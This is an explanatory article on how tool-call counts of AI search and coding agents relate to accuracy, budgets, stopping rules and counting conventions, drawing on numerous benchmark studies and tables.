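| B | 60 | 25 | 40 | 70 | 43 |

Agent B makes nearly five times as many calls as agent A and solves three times as many questions. But each agent makes more calls when it fails than when it succeeds. A makes twice as many, and B makes nearly three times as many.

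How much variance the call count explains depends on whether one compares agents or individual runs. With only two agents, average call counts explain 100% of the difference in accuracy, because a straight line always fits two points. Across the 200 individual runs, the relationship is negative, with successes averaging 20 calls and failures 30, and the call count explains only about 4.5% of the variance in outcomes.

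Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared individual runs or the average scores of different set-ups. Since model choice was one of its three factors, the analysis must have covered more than one model, and set-ups that used more tokens may also have been better in other ways. Token use is also an imperfect measure of tool calls, because a long page or a long stretch of reasoning uses many tokens without adding a call. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that an agent will do better on a given question if it makes more calls.

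Raising agent A's budget to 43 calls wouldn't make it search like agent B. When A fails, it stops after 10 calls, and it may not use the other 33 well. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling the older model's token budget.

Programming agents show a pattern much like the one in the example. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, those that solved it took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 versus 39.6), and this was true of 63% of the tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The paper also found that the more successful agents tended to read more code before editing it and to spend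 more of their steps on testing, so their extra steps may come from a better way of working.

Across search agents, call count and accuracy are less consistently related. In the K-BrowseComp results, a model's average number of calls correlates with its accuracy at about +0.47, but this drops to +0.32 without A.X-4.0, and ten models are too few to rule out chance. In the comparison of GLM 5.1 with GPT-OSS-120B, the agent that searched less performed much better. An agent's average call count is therefore weak evidence of how good it is, even though its longest runs are usually the most likely to fail.

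## When agents stop, and what a larger budget buys

When Agent A in the last example fails, it gives up after ten calls, even if its software would allow many more. The number of calls used therefore depends on when an agent stops as well as on the question. *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents on misleading evidence, treats stopping as one of the agent's possible actions. Before each search, the agent's policy (its way of choosing what to do next) selects either a new query or "stop". Two agents with different policies can stop at different points on the same question with the same documents.

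### A simple stopping rule

The textbook rule is to make another call if its expected gain exceeds the penalty for making it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each call carries a penalty of 0.05. The gain from a call is then the increase in the chance of a correct answer. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should make another call if it expects the call to raise that chance to 70%, but not if it expects an increase to only 62%.

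This works well when each call helps no more than the one before, but it fails when calls help only in combination. Suppose an agent has to find the composer of *The Salt Road*, then the composer's birthplace, then the age of the town's oldest bridge. Learning the composer and the town doesn't improve its guess at the bridge's age, but the third call raises its chance of a correct answer by 0.30.

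| Calls made | Total gain | Total cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |

An agent that looks only one call ahead calculates a net loss of 0.05 and makes no calls, while one that looks three calls ahead calculates a net gain of 0.15 and proceeds.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, work out the mathematics for a related problem, in which software decides how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before a run. Let *V*ₜ be the expected value of the task with the first *t* tools, *c* the cost of the next tool, and λ the price of one unit of cost. The one-step rule adds the next tool if

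(*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ) / *c* ≥ λ

If the task succeeds only with every required tool, the gain *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ is the probability that the next tool completes the set. The gain is zero while two or more required tools are missing, as with the first two calls in the example. Feng and colleagues therefore compare the payoff from stopping now with the best payoff from any longer list, and stop only if none of the longer lists does better.

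They can calculate that comparison exactly only for past tasks, where they know which tools were required. During a live search, the agent also doesn't know whether its next call will work. Suppose that each of the three calls succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent quits at the first failure. Its expected net gain is

0.30*p*³ − 0.05(1 + *p* + *p*²)

This is positive only if *p* is above about 0.72. An agent that expects 80% of its searches to work should therefore start searching, while one that expects 70% should answer at once. Both follow the same far-sighted rule on the same question, but one may use three calls and the other none.

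### Knowing that a search is failing

Many agents keep searching even when they recognise that their searches are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-hop questions from HotpotQA, a budget of eight actions and a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. After each result, they asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't influence the run.

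The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

One explanation is that the agents didn't know their searches were limited. Zhang and colleagues tested this by stating the budget, showing a counter and warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) then answered more often, but mostly on their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made roughly twice as many calls to the broken tool and solved no more questions, so the call count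 in those runs mainly measured the budget.

Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. Enforcing it in software worked reliably. After five useless results in a row, the software allowed the agent only to answer. The enforced rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across six patterns of tool failure from 50.1% to 59.8%.

Each question in this experiment had a collection of just ten paragraphs, so five useless results are strong evidence of a broken tool. They would be much weaker evidence on BrowseComp, where an agent working through 40 pharmacist composers should expect many useless results before it reaches the right one, and this rule would often stop it too soon.

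Another option is to track whether the agent is still finding new documents. Soudani and colleagues use an outside controller that can let the agent continue, prompt it to rethink, or stop it. The controller steps in mainly when the share of new documents drops and stays down, and it prefers prompting to stopping if parts of the question remain uncovered. But it is instructed to let the agent continue while new documents keep arriving, even if the agent has already covered the whole question, which could prolong the search unnecessarily.

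Outside control can also keep an agent from stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop that prevents an agent from finishing until it has tried more options. In one of the paper's two runs, the agent did the extra work and kept its original answer. The extra work may have made that answer more trustworthy, but the longer run didn't indicate a harder problem.

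### Telling an agent how many calls it has left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a study by Google and university researchers, treat the budget as a constraint. For an agent π with a separate budget *b*ᵢ for each tool *i*, the aim is to

maximise E[ **1**{ *ŷ*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) } ] subject to *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool and question

Here *ŷ*(*x*) is the agent's answer to question *x*, *y*(*x*) is the correct answer, and *c*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of calls the agent makes to tool *i*. The objective is accuracy.

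This objective does not penalize calls below the cap, so an agent that followed it strictly would leave budget unused only if more searching would not improve its chances. Under the one-step rule, an agent may also stop early to save money.

To compare what agents spend, the study adds up the cost of tokens and tool calls:

*C*(*x*) = *c*_token(*x*) + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*x*) · *P*ᵢ

*P*ᵢ is the price of one call to tool *i*, which the researchers set at $0.001 for both searches and page openings. With a cap of 100 calls per tool, an ordinary agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 15.6 calls per question. These cost about 1.6 cents of the 9.9-cent total, and most of the rest went to tokens. A call can still be expensive, because the model uses tokens to read what it returns.

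The study's Budget Tracker is a short block of text that the software adds after each tool result, showing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. The accompanying advice is that an agent with at least 70% of its budget left should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages. Below 30%, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should avoid whichever tool has nearly run out.

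The main results on BrowseComp, all for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, are:

| Set-up | Cap per tool | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| Ordinary agent | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| Ordinary agent | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |
| BATS | 100 | 87.3 | 13.6 | about $1.10 | 24.6% |

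Raising the ordinary agent's cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent usually stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and it wasn't told how much budget remained. With the tracker and a cap of 10, it did about as well as it had without it at a cap of 100, and used 40% fewer searches.

At a cap of 100, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Repeated runs of each set-up varied by about a point, so this gain alone is weak evidence. But the tracker improved the average score in all nine combinations of three models and three test sets, which makes a real benefit likely. It is less clear whether the benefit came from knowing the budget. The advice about batching queries and opening pages might help even without a counter, and the study didn't test the advice and the counter separately.

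### How BATS plans and verifies

BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling) is the study's fuller method. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can produce candidates and those that only help confirm one, like the opera's closure after two nights. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, marks each as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records how many calls each step took. It never deletes old steps, so that it doesn't repeat them by accident.

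When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step goes through the clues and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then makes one of three decisions:

- If every clue is satisfied, it stores the answer as verified.
- If a few clues remain unverified but the approach looks sound and the budget allows, the agent continues.
- If a clue contradicts the answer, or too little budget remains for this approach, the agent switches to another one.

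After storing a verified answer, the software summarises the attempt and starts a new one with the remaining budget. Once the agent has used up its budget for either tool, a language model chooses among the verified answers.

BATS scored 24.6% with these further attempts, but 18.7% when it stopped at its first verified answer. The extra attempts helped because some first answers were wrong despite passing verification. The early-stopping version scored 17.0% without planning and 15.4% without verification.

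BATS cost about eleven times as much per question as the ordinary agent with the same cap. The result is also old by the standards of late 2026, when single agents score above 90% on BrowseComp. It matters here mainly because the same model, with the same cap, used about six times as many calls and got nearly twice as many questions right.

### What "requires more" meant

Liu and colleagues capped some of their tests at 50 searches because, they wrote, only 0.8% of the BrowseComp questions "requires more". That 0.8%, or about ten of the 1,266 questions, is the share on which the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro agent reached 50 searches.

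In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) seem to show the opposite. When they raised their agent's cap in steps from 2 turns to 2,048 on 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, most steeply between 16 and 128 turns. The abstract and conclusion give a rise from 3.5% to 42.5% over the same range, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large either way.

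Both findings can be true because the 0.8% describes when one agent stopped. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 88% of the questions wrong with a cap of 50, so for most questions its search count measures how long it searched before failing. The same study shows that the figure depends on the agent, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the 50-search cap on 14.2% of the same questions, about 18 times as often as Pro. When BATS kept Pro searching, Pro averaged 87 searches and solved many more questions.

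IterResearch can use a long run partly because it keeps its context small. The agent rewrites a report of its findings at each turn instead of keeping every result, and the software then discards everything except the question, the report, and the latest action and its result. The context stays within 40,000 tokens however long the run lasts. IterResearch scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, while an ordinary agent trained on the same data scored 25.4% with a larger context.

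With a cap of 2,048 turns, the agent used 80.1 turns on average, so at most about 4% of runs (80.1 / 2,048) could have reached the cap. The result therefore doesn't show that BrowseComp questions need 2,048 turns, and the larger caps mattered mainly for a minority of long runs. A cap of two turns leaves an agent almost no chance to search, so much of the rise from 5.5% shows only that the questions require searching.

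Chen and colleagues also trained their agent to finish sooner. Under their reward, a step *t* in a successful run of *T* steps earns

*r*ₜ = γ^(*T* − *t*)

where γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.99, the first step of a successful run would earn about 0.91 when the run took 10 steps, but only 0.37 when it took 100. Agents trained with this reward averaged 18.04 turns across six test sets, compared with 19.13 for agents trained without the discount, and their average accuracy was about the same. So a developer can lower an agent's call counts by changing how it is trained, while the questions stay exactly as hard as they were.

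### Making agents continue

One remedy for agents that stop too early is to refuse their first answer. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, did this on 100 BrowseComp questions. Each time the agent answered, the software gave it more tool calls and told it to explore other approaches. One round more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds.

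A higher cap had much less effect without an instruction to keep going. When the researchers raised Qwen3-2507's cap from 15 calls to 50, the agent used only a few more calls and its accuracy fell somewhat.

Each further round of forcing brought a smaller gain, and eventually accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reason coherently over very long runs. Being told to look for alternatives may also make an agent abandon correct answers. An agent with 27 of 100 questions right would fall to 25% accuracy if another round corrected two wrong answers but spoiled four right ones, even though it had searched more on every question.

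Failed runs in OpenResearcher are longer than successful ones, but this doesn't mean agents should stop sooner. Some long runs would have failed at any length, and others might have succeeded with a few more calls.

The same study found that extra calls were better used to check answers. GLM-4.5 made about 75 calls to search for an answer on BrowseComp, but only 18 to check one. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared two ways for the model to use a larger budget. Running more independent attempts and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8% with about 560 extra calls. Having a second agent check the candidate answers raised it from 35.7% to 45% with about 100 extra calls.

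More attempts did make it more likely that at least one was right. With 32 attempts per question, GLM-4.5 found the correct answer at least once on 67% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 41%. In the remaining 26% of questions, the agent had found the answer but had no way to recognise it. Counting the calls in all 32 attempts would make it seem that the answers to these questions were mainly hard to find.

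### When the cap does cut runs short

Raising a cap is most likely to help when many runs reach it. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, tested an agent on 258 questions about a fictional bicycle factory, such as how many orders were late for each type of customer. The facts are stored in a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts and data tables that the agent explores with general-purpose tools. The researchers generated each answer by running a database program before a model wrote the question, so they knew every question had an answer in the data.

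In a summer 2026 experiment, DeepSeek V4-Flash ran with caps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls. The agent was told its cap and received a warning after using about 80% of it. At a cap of 10, it ran out of calls on 118 questions and scored 63.6%. At a cap of 30, it ran out on 11. Accuracy rose sharply up to about 30 calls and then levelled off, while the average number of turns settled at about 13.

Dragic and colleagues conclude that about 30 calls are enough for these questions. For this agent, that estimate is much better supported than the 0.8% figure for BrowseComp, because the agent solved most of the questions and raising the cap further had no measurable effect. The average number of calls would be a poor cap because some runs take longer. This agent averaged 13 turns but still needed a cap of around 30.

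The budget at which accuracy levels off depends on the task. The factory database is small and its links lead towards the answer, while a BrowseComp agent may have to test an unknown number of candidates. Even in the graph study, a weaker agent might level off earlier because it gives up, and on a chart of accuracy against budget this would look much the same as levelling off because it has found the answers. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check how accurate the agent is where the curve flattens and how many runs end because the agent chose to answer.

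A newer test of the Budget Tracker shows how costly a tight cap can be. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Cap | Ordinary agent: calls used | Ordinary agent: tasks solved | With tracker: calls used | With tracker: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.0 | 36.8% | 45.7 | 55.4% |
| 60 | 50.7 | 53.2% | not tested | not tested |
| 70 | 53.6 | 63.0% | 55.1 | 70.0% |

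This agent averaged 46 calls out of 50, which suggests that, unlike the BrowseComp agent, it often reached its cap. Allowing it 20 more calls raised its success rate by 26 points, so the score at a cap of 50 understated what it could do. At that same cap, adding the tracker raised the success rate by 18.6 points. With the same model and almost exactly the same number of calls, the agent with the tracker solved half as many again of the same tasks. The tracker probably helped because it let the agent take its limit into account and submit its work before the software cut it off.

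### Estimating what the next call is worth

Some recent systems try to put the rule about expected gains into practice. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller that chooses at each step whether the agent should search, split the question into parts, or answer. It gives each possible action *k* a value-of-information score:

score(*k*) = max(0, *u*(*k*)) / (*d*(*k*) + ε)

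The numerator, *u*(*k*), is the action's estimated progress plus signals about the question's structure, minus a penalty that depends on how much budget is left. The denominator reflects how much of the remaining budget the action is likely to use, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After some further checks, the controller picks the action with the highest score.

The score is a hand-built estimate, not a true calculation of expected value. It also covers only the next step, so relying on it alone could lead to the mistake in the three-call example. The further checks partly guard against this by requiring a minimum amount of searching on questions that combine several facts and by discouraging early answers.

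Fang and colleagues tested the controller on four multi-hop question sets, including HotpotQA, at four budget levels. With Qwen3-32B, it performed best in 7 of the 16 combinations and tied for best in two more. It beat BATS in 10 of the 16. Its advantage was largest at low budgets, where one wasted search matters most. Removing the penalty for a shrinking budget hurt performance more than removing any other part of the controller's score.

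A larger budget didn't always help. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, the agent's score for word overlap with the correct answers was 0.60 at the second-highest budget and 0.56 at the highest. The researchers suggest that a larger budget can lead to redundant searches, though the drop could be due to chance on such a small set. The experiment is also weak evidence about long searches, because even the highest budget allowed only three calls.

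### Whether agents respond to prices

An agent can follow a cost-based rule only if it can judge how much a call would help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this judgment in models choosing whether to use a tool once or not at all. They ran each model on the same questions under three conditions, in which it had no tool, had to use the tool, or could choose. Comparing the first two shows whether a call would have helped, and the third shows whether the model chose well.

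In one task, models described people, products and other entities from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Given the choice, it searched on 32% of the questions. If it had always picked the better option, it would have scored 0.94 and searched on 39%. So GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but frequently on the wrong questions.

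The figure of 0.94 probably overstates how much better a model could do, because it comes from taking the higher of two scores after seeing both. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so the higher of two attempts would tend to beat the average even if search made no difference.

Search also made some answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B answered 150 of the 500 questions well without searching, but its answers to 48 of them got worse when it had to search. Search improved its answers to 154 of the other 350.

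Wu and colleagues tested how models respond to price by telling them they had $10,000 to spend across 500 questions and varying the price of a search from nothing to $10,000. The budget would cover one search per question at $20 a search, but only one search in total at $10,000. One version of the prompt stated how many searches the model could still afford, and the other left the model to work that out.

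The models responded unevenly and sometimes counterproductively. They often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt, and they were poor at saving their searches for the questions that would benefit most. The researchers had more success with a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model can answer without searching. With enough budget to search on 40% of the questions, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.78 when the classifier allocated the searches and 0.74 when the software allowed the model's own choices until the budget ran out.

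Zhang and colleagues tested prices in repeated searching, using the same numbers as the three-call example, a price of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. After five useless results, the small models should have answered. They were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered then and at most 7% if they continued, even before subtracting the price of the extra calls. With the price in the prompt, they still waited until the deadline to answer and did no better than with a stated budget alone.

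Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to the price by answering almost every question, whether or not its evidence was good. This brought its success close to what it achieved with the enforced stopping rule. But an agent that becomes more willing to answer every question isn't weighing the value of each call, and its shorter runs are weak evidence of which questions were easy.

### Budgets based on the type of query

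Anthropic took a more practical approach for the research system it described in 2025. Its early agents sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple query or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic found that agents struggled to judge how much effort a task deserved, so it wrote guidelines into the prompt:

| Type of query | Agents | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
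| Direct comparison | 2–4 helpers | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 helpers | no figure given |

A comparison may therefore use 20 to 60 helper calls, up to 20 times as many as the simplest factual query. These figures are rules of thumb for the lead agent in Anthropic's system, which was built around Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and are not a hard cap. Anthropic published no test of other values.

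When a lead agent sets the search budget, it judges the query's difficulty before searching, and that judgment influences the number of tool calls. It may allow too few calls for an obscure fact that looks simple, and dozens for an easy comparison. If a researcher used these counts to label queries by difficulty, the labels would largely repeat the lead agent's first guess.

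## Why counts from different agents and tools are hard to compare

In Anthropic's research system, answering a question that asks for a direct comparison may involve 20 to 60 tool calls by helper agents. If each request to a helper counts as one call, a log of the lead agent alone would show only two to four. Counts differ like this whenever agents group their requests differently or use different tools, even for the same question and documents.

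### One search, five records

Suppose an agent is looking for the pharmacist who wrote a single opera and has six candidates left. It runs one search on each to find out whose opera closed after two nights. It can send these six queries in several ways:

| How the agent sends the queries | Turns | Tool calls in the log | Queries run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three separate calls per turn | 2 | 6 | 6 |
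| One call per turn, each with a list of three queries | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| One block of code that runs all six | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| One request to a helper, whose own calls go uncounted | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The search engine does the same work in every row, but the logged count ranges from one call to six. If the log included the helper's calls, the last row's count would be seven, because the request to the helper is also a call.

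Packaging can also change how many queries the agent runs. The table assumes that it always runs all six, but an agent that searches one candidate at a time can stop when it finds the right one. If the right composer is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, this takes 3.5 queries on average. With batches of three, the agent runs three queries half the time and six otherwise, for an average of 4.5, and with a single batch it always runs six. Larger batches therefore take fewer turns but use more queries on average.

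### Parallel calls

In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with GPT-5 on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. Before each turn, they told the agent in a message how many calls to make if it still needed any. The table shows the results with a limit of 100 turns. Each call count is an estimate, equal to the calls requested per turn times the number of turns before the final answer.

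| Calls requested per turn | Turns | Calls (estimated) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 45 | 66% |
| 2 | 27.1 | 52 | 68% |
| 3 | 23.8 | 68 | 68% |
| 5 | 19.9 | 95 | 60% |
| 8 | 15.2 | 114 | 63% |

With three calls per turn, the agent needed about half as many turns as with one, but made roughly 50% more calls. Its accuracy differed by two points on 100 questions, which could easily be chance. The questions might therefore seem to have become easier to someone counting turns, but harder to someone counting calls.

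Cost and time fell with the number of turns. Making three calls per turn cut the cost of 100 questions from $102.50 to $65.70 and the average time per question from 1,523 seconds to 904. The model reasons once per turn, so bundling calls reduces the amount of reasoning even when it adds searches.

Some of the extra calls were also useful. One question required a tuition figure from a Virginia Tech PDF that the page reader couldn't retrieve, and the model that summarised pages made up an answer. The agent that made one call at a time accepted the invented figure. The agent that made parallel calls asked for the information in several ways, got conflicting answers and searched elsewhere.

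Parallel calls don't always reduce the number of turns. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 78.0 turns to 52.5, but Qwen3-235B went from 18.5 to 52.1. The instruction to make parallel calls may have kept Qwen3-235B searching when it would otherwise have stopped.

### Lists of queries in SearchAuditor

A single call can also contain several requests. *SearchAuditor* counts a call once however many queries or page addresses it lists, and separately counts each query or page as an "atomic tool operation". Its 1,243 failed runs average 36.7 calls, or 57.3 atomic operations, with medians of 21 and 35.

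All eight agents had the same two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages, but they used lists very differently:

| Agent | Tool calls | Single operations | Operations per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 | 97.7 | 1.5 |
| OpenSeeker | 59.5 | 79.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 83.4 | 1.4 |
| OpenResearcher | 40.4 | 36.8 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.1 | 79.5 | 2.8 |
| Quest-35B | 14.9 | 20.8 | 1.4 |
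| Tongyi DeepResearch | 7.4 | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6.9 | 25.5 | 3.7 |

Kimi-K2.6 made fewer than half as many calls as OpenSeeker but performed slightly more individual operations. Quest-35B made twice as many calls as Tongyi DeepResearch but performed almost exactly the same number of operations. OpenResearcher performed fewer operations than calls because some of its requests to read pages contained no address, and each of these counts as one call and zero operations.

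No single conversion factor would make the counts comparable. Across all runs, the average is about 1.6 operations per call. At that rate, Kimi-K2.6's 28.1 calls would amount to 44 operations, little more than half the actual number.

The choice of unit may also affect conclusions about how agents fail. *SearchAuditor* reports that agents with a higher median number of calls had a smaller share of failures in which they never looked for the key evidence (correlation −0.88 across eight agents). Kimi-K2.6 ranks in the lower half by calls but third by single operations, so the correlation might be weaker or stronger if the analysis used operations.

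The differences between agents are also weak evidence about question difficulty. Every agent attempted the same pool of questions, but the collection includes only failed runs, so each agent's average covers a different set of questions.

### Calls made by a helper

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* shows how much a log can omit when an agent delegates. The study tested four models on the same 720 questions about code in two set-ups. In one, the agent searched a ready-made index of the code. In the other, a planning agent could delegate exploration to a helper, which worked separately and returned a short result.

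The helpers made 68.8% of all calls in the second set-up. On average, the planner used a helper 2.1 times per run, and the helper made about ten calls each time.

Averaged over the four models, the agents made 8.3 calls per question with the index and 30.2 with the planner and helper. If the researchers had logged only the planner's calls, the second figure would have been about 9.4, and the two set-ups would have seemed to involve nearly the same amount of work.

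Even with every call counted, the two set-ups rank the models very differently:

| Model | Calls with index | Accuracy | Calls with planner and helper | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.4 | 54.2% | 15.5 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 | 48.4% | 20.6 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 89.3% | 44.6 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 | 68.8% | 40.1 | 58.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most calls with the index and the fewest with the planner and helper. Its count was about a third higher with the planner and helper than with the index, while Qwen3-235B's was more than eleven times as high. The set-ups gave the agents different search tools, so delegation may not be the only reason for the increases. Whatever the reason, a simple correction, such as dividing every count from the planner-and-helper set-up by 3.6, would not make the counts comparable.

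### Calls packed into code

Code can hide even more calls than lists or helpers. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting app. The agent has to change a database rather than answer a search question, for example by booking a meeting room for the first hour when four colleagues are all free. But it first has to find the relevant information, often through dozens of lookups.

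In the basic version, the agent makes each lookup or change as a separate tool call. In the other version, it can also write a block of Python that runs many lookups or changes but counts as one call. This option made every model more accurate and reduced the average number of calls per task from 60.4 to 15.9. The number of turns fell much less, from 14.9 to 9.9, because agents had already been making several calls per turn.

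Zheng and colleagues then averaged each model's results in each of the three domains, which gave 33 pairs of a model and a domain. Across these pairs, the correlation between the number of calls and the score was +0.57 when agents made calls one at a time and −0.36 when they could pack calls into code.

The paper presents the positive correlation under the heading "Harder tasks require more interaction", but the correlation is between calls and scores, not calls and difficulty. If harder tasks were the main reason for higher counts, we would expect more calls to go with lower scores. Within each domain, all 11 models attempted the same tasks and the correlation was still between +0.61 and +0.89, so task difficulty can't explain why some models made more calls than others. A more plausible explanation is that the better models gathered more of the necessary information before they changed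 anything.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence because the 33 pairs come from only 11 models. It also partly reflects how readily each model writes code. Meta's Muse-Spark-1.1, which the researchers tested separately, shows how large this effect can be. It made 71.6 calls per task without code on the 265 tasks it could complete, the most of any model, but 8.8 with code, the second fewest. On the same tasks, MiniMax-M3 went from 52.9 calls without code to 27.9 with code, which was then the highest count.

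### Better tools, same questions

The differences described so far come mainly from how agents package their calls, but the quality of the tools matters too. In the first version of *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues ran the same agents on the same questions and documents with different retrievers. These included BM25, an older method that matches words in the query to words in the documents, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares their meaning. With the full question as the query, BM25 placed 1.4% of the gold documents in its top five results, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 18.5%.

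The better retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and reduced its searches from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. GPT-5 gave about a third fewer wrong answers, but its search count fell by only 6%. The questions were much easier for the agent with the better retriever, but a difficulty label based on search counts would barely have changed.

The agent's reasoning-effort setting had a far larger effect. With the better retriever, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 1.9 searches at low effort and 23.9 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. A reader therefore needs to know the reasoning setting as well as the model's name to interpret a search count.

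Li and colleagues changed only the agent's tools in another test, also on BrowseComp-Plus. Adding *open* and *find* to search cut the average number of calls from about 71 to 50 and raised accuracy from 43.9% to 62.2%. The agent made 161 calls per correct answer with search alone, 95 with search and *open*, and 80 with all three tools. It also used about 35% fewer tokens with all three than with search alone, so the drop in calls did not come from replacing many small calls with a few large ones.

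But adding a tool doesn't always reduce the count. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents, its average number of searches per question rose from 8.7 to 10.0, and it also read an average of 1.9 documents. Its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The number of searches may have risen because GPT-4.1 had been stopping early and full documents gave it new leads to follow. Li and colleagues' agent was already making dozens of searches, so it may have been able to replace some of them with reading.

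### Counting single operations

The simplest fix is to count every query and every page separately, including those inside lists, code and helpers' runs. All five rows in the six-composer example would then have the same total.

Counting queries instead of calls wouldn't remove the effect that grouping queries has on what the agent does. An agent that sends all six queries at once runs all six, while one that sends them one at a time and can stop early runs 3.5 on average. Lin and colleagues' agent also made more calls when it made them in parallel, and the extra calls were additional searches rather than the same searches counted differently.

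The amount of work in a single query also varies. One of Lin and colleagues' questions was about a football match between 1990 and 1994. The agent that made one call at a time put the referee's nationality, the yellow cards, the substitutions and the years into one long query, which returned poor results. The agent that made parallel calls searched separately for lists of referees at the 1990 and 1994 World Cups. The first agent has a lower operation count because it tried to do too much in one query.

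Code can inflate the count, because a short loop can page through hundreds of records and each lookup would count as much as a carefully chosen search. The total would then depend heavily on how many records a tool returns at a time.

### Fixing the tools and documents

Another repair is to give every agent the same documents and search index. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, show why this isn't enough. They ran GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-Plus in three harnesses, all with the same index:

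| Harness | Searches per question | Tokens returned per search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 4.5 | 26,316 | 84.7% |
| OpenResearcher | 12.1 | 3,690 | 91.5% |
| CORE | 16.8 | 3,365 | 94.9% |

The agent ran the fewest searches in the Tongyi DeepResearch harness but had the most to read, because each search there returned far more text. Multiplying the first two columns gives about 118,000 tokens of search results per question, compared with 57,000 in CORE.

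The search counts also leave out requests to read documents, and a search with several queries counts as one. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the agent divided its work between searching and reading. For a fair comparison, the index, the reading tools, the length of the results and the way the harness handles lists would all have to be the same.

Giving every agent the same tools removes one source of variation, but models still differ in how much they search. In the CORE harness, Vuong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 averaged 16.8 searches per question and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 5.1.

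### Weighting calls by price

One way to add up different kinds of tool calls is to price them. AgentHop charges more for reading a section of a paper than for some other actions, and the combined cost in the Budget Tracker study is the sum of tool fees and token costs. These measures help with planning a budget, but they don't provide a neutral scale for comparing agents.

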